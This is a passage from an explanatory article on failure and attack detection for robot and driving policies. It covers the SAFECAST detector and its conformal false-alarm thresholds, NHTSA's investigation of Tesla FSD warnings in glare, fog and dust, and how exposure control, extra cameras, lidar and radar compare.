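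In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to predict failure itself. They build on SAFE, an earlier detector that reads a VLA's internal features at each step. A small network, trained on complete runs that people labelled as successes or failures, converts these features into a risk score. The detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that can change during the run.

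Conformal prediction sets this threshold from a separate group of successful runs, called calibration runs. The user chooses a rate α, and the method sets the threshold so that at most about a fraction α of successful runs should cross it. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.1, about ten may cross. The guarantee holds only if later runs resemble the calibration runs. If a new lamp raises the risk score even when the robot succeeds, the detector will produce more false alarms than the user chose.

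SAFECAST therefore adds altered runs to both the training and the calibration data. The main simulated version uses scenes with distracting objects and reworded instructions. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of failures the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The detectors' scores are averages over several values of α.

| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
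|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE for all four policies, but on the real π0 robot its F1 score was lower than that of a rule that predicts failure every time. That rule would be useless in practice because it would stop every successful run too. It scores well because this robot failed in about 58% of the test runs, and F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving a successful run unflagged. The comparison still shows how many failures the detector missed.

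On the real robot, the original calibration set for π0 also contained only 14 successful runs. With so few, conformal prediction cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/15, or about 7%, even if conditions never change.

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested lighting and texture separately in simulation. They trained detectors on runs under warm dim light, cool bright light and near-darkness, and on runs with red, blue and marble tabletops. Training on several lights or textures worked at least as well as training on one. But adding all the new variations together generally did worse than the simpler mixture of distracting objects and reworded instructions. The test runs covered many kinds of change at once, so the scores don't measure how reliably the detectors would predict a failure caused by lighting.

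### How often false alarms occur

The effect of a 1% false-alarm rate depends on how often the detector makes a decision. A detector that checks every action of an Atari agent choosing 15 actions per second would raise a false alarm about every seven seconds. SAFECAST's rate applies to a whole run, so a rate of 1% would mean one false alarm in a hundred successful tasks.

One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would begin only once in a million steps, or about every 18 hours. But consecutive four-frame stacks share three frames, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Waiting also misses short attacks. If the detector has a 71.3% chance of catching each attacked frame, it has only a 36% chance of catching three in a row.

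Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is attacked, and the detector catches 90% of attacked frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million frames, it will correctly flag 90 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false.

### What to do after an alarm

Lin and colleagues let the agent act on the predicted frame after an alarm. In the games they tested, this preserved much more of the score than choosing random actions. But a predicted frame can't show something unexpected that has just entered the scene. A robot could use predicted frames briefly to finish a movement, but it shouldn't drive down a street on them alone.

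For a robot arm, stopping is often the better response. If p is the probability that the task will fail, stopping makes sense when

p × (cost of failure) > cost of stopping

If breaking a glass is 20 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the arm should stop once the probability of breaking it exceeds 5%. A person could then move the arm out of a difficult position or correct its next action. Rajaprakash and colleagues suggest using these corrections to improve the policy and the detector.

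Stopping is less simple for a car, because a sudden stop on a motorway can cause another crash. The alarm must come early enough for the driver to take over or for the car to slow down gradually. A car moving at 30 metres per second has only 30 metres left if the alarm comes one second before impact.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The timing of warnings is central to a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, opened a preliminary investigation, PE24031, in October 2024. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

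The investigation concerns nine crashes in which one person died and another was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD system uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began moving away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was poor.

NHTSA is concerned that this software fails to recognise glare and airborne material such as dust, or warns the driver too late. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA found similar crashes in Tesla's responses, and reports that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

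Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. It told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also said that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the regulator NHTSA asks how Tesla balanced missed warnings against false ones. It requests details of changes that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking, including any increase in missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A quieter alert may make false warnings less annoying, but drivers may also miss real ones.

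### Allegations and findings

The July letter still describes an "alleged defect", and NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to respond. An engineering analysis can end with a recall or with NHTSA closing the case. NHTSA observed the late and missing alerts in particular crashes, and it was still investigating whether they amount to a safety defect in the whole fleet.

The count of nine crashes also isn't enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA asked for the distance driven each month with FSD and with other driving modes, which would help. A fair comparison would also require knowing how much of that driving took place in fog, dust or glare.

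Glare and fog can remove information from an image, but the published documents don't show how much each camera image still contained. If the vehicle ahead was visible in the recording, a better network could have detected it; otherwise, training on such images would not have helped.

The investigation provides no evidence about changes in colour or texture. A policy may fail because a road has an unusual surface or a vehicle has unfamiliar paint, even though the camera captures both clearly. The detection software in this case checks for poor visibility, so it might give no warning.

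### Exposure, extra cameras, radar and lidar

Exposure control is the easiest remedy for a scene that is evenly dark or bright, and the SO-101 tests suggest it can work well. It can't fix a large difference in brightness within one image. Suppose a camera records values up to 255, and at a given exposure the road would measure 200 and the low sun 20,000. Cutting the exposure by a factor of 100 brings the sun down to 200 but the road down to 2. A vehicle 10% darker than the road would then measure 1.8, which the camera also rounds to 2, so the image no longer distinguishes the vehicle from the road.

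A camera with a wider dynamic range can record both the sun and the vehicle. It might use a more capable sensor or combine a short exposure with a long one. The extra detail helps only if it reaches the policy, and converting the image back to 256 brightness levels can remove it. NHTSA asked Tesla how far its "direct photon count" update reduces glare and whether it would have helped in each crash. The name suggests that the network uses measurements closer to the raw sensor data.

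Fog is harder because it weakens contrast before the light reaches the camera. A standard approximation for the contrast that remains at distance d is

C = C₀ e^(−3d/V)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If V is 100 metres, an object keeps 22% of its contrast at 50 metres and 0.25% at 200 metres. For an object with full contrast, 0.25% is less than one step of an 8-bit image. A camera with finer brightness steps could record the difference in principle, but image noise may hide it.

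Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. It works in darkness and isn't affected by a lamp's colour. Fog, however, weakens each pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If the fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light, only 5% of the pulse's strength survives the round trip to an object 50 metres away, before counting other losses. Radar uses much longer waves, which pass through fog and dust far more easily, but it gives a coarser picture.

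A second camera helps if the same problem is unlikely to affect both views, as with the wrist camera in LIBERO-Plus. Two cameras facing the sun offer much less protection. If glare blinds each camera 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time when the events are independent, but 10% of the time when glare always blinds both at once.

| Remedy | Dim room | Low sun | Fog or dust | Unfamiliar colours |
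|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure control | Usually helps | Helps a little | Little help | No help |
| Wider dynamic range | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | No help |
| Second camera | Depends on position | Helps if it faces another way | Helps if it is much closer | May help |
| Lidar | Helps | Usually helps | Limited by scattering | Helps with shape and distance |
| Radar | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps with distance and speed |

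Radar and lidar can't replace a camera when the task depends on colour, such as picking up the red bowl or obeying a traffic light. A policy also has to learn how to combine the sensors. If it trained only in clear weather, where the camera was always reliable, it may still depend on the camera in fog even though the radar shows a vehicle ahead. Training should therefore include cases in which one sensor fails and the others still work.
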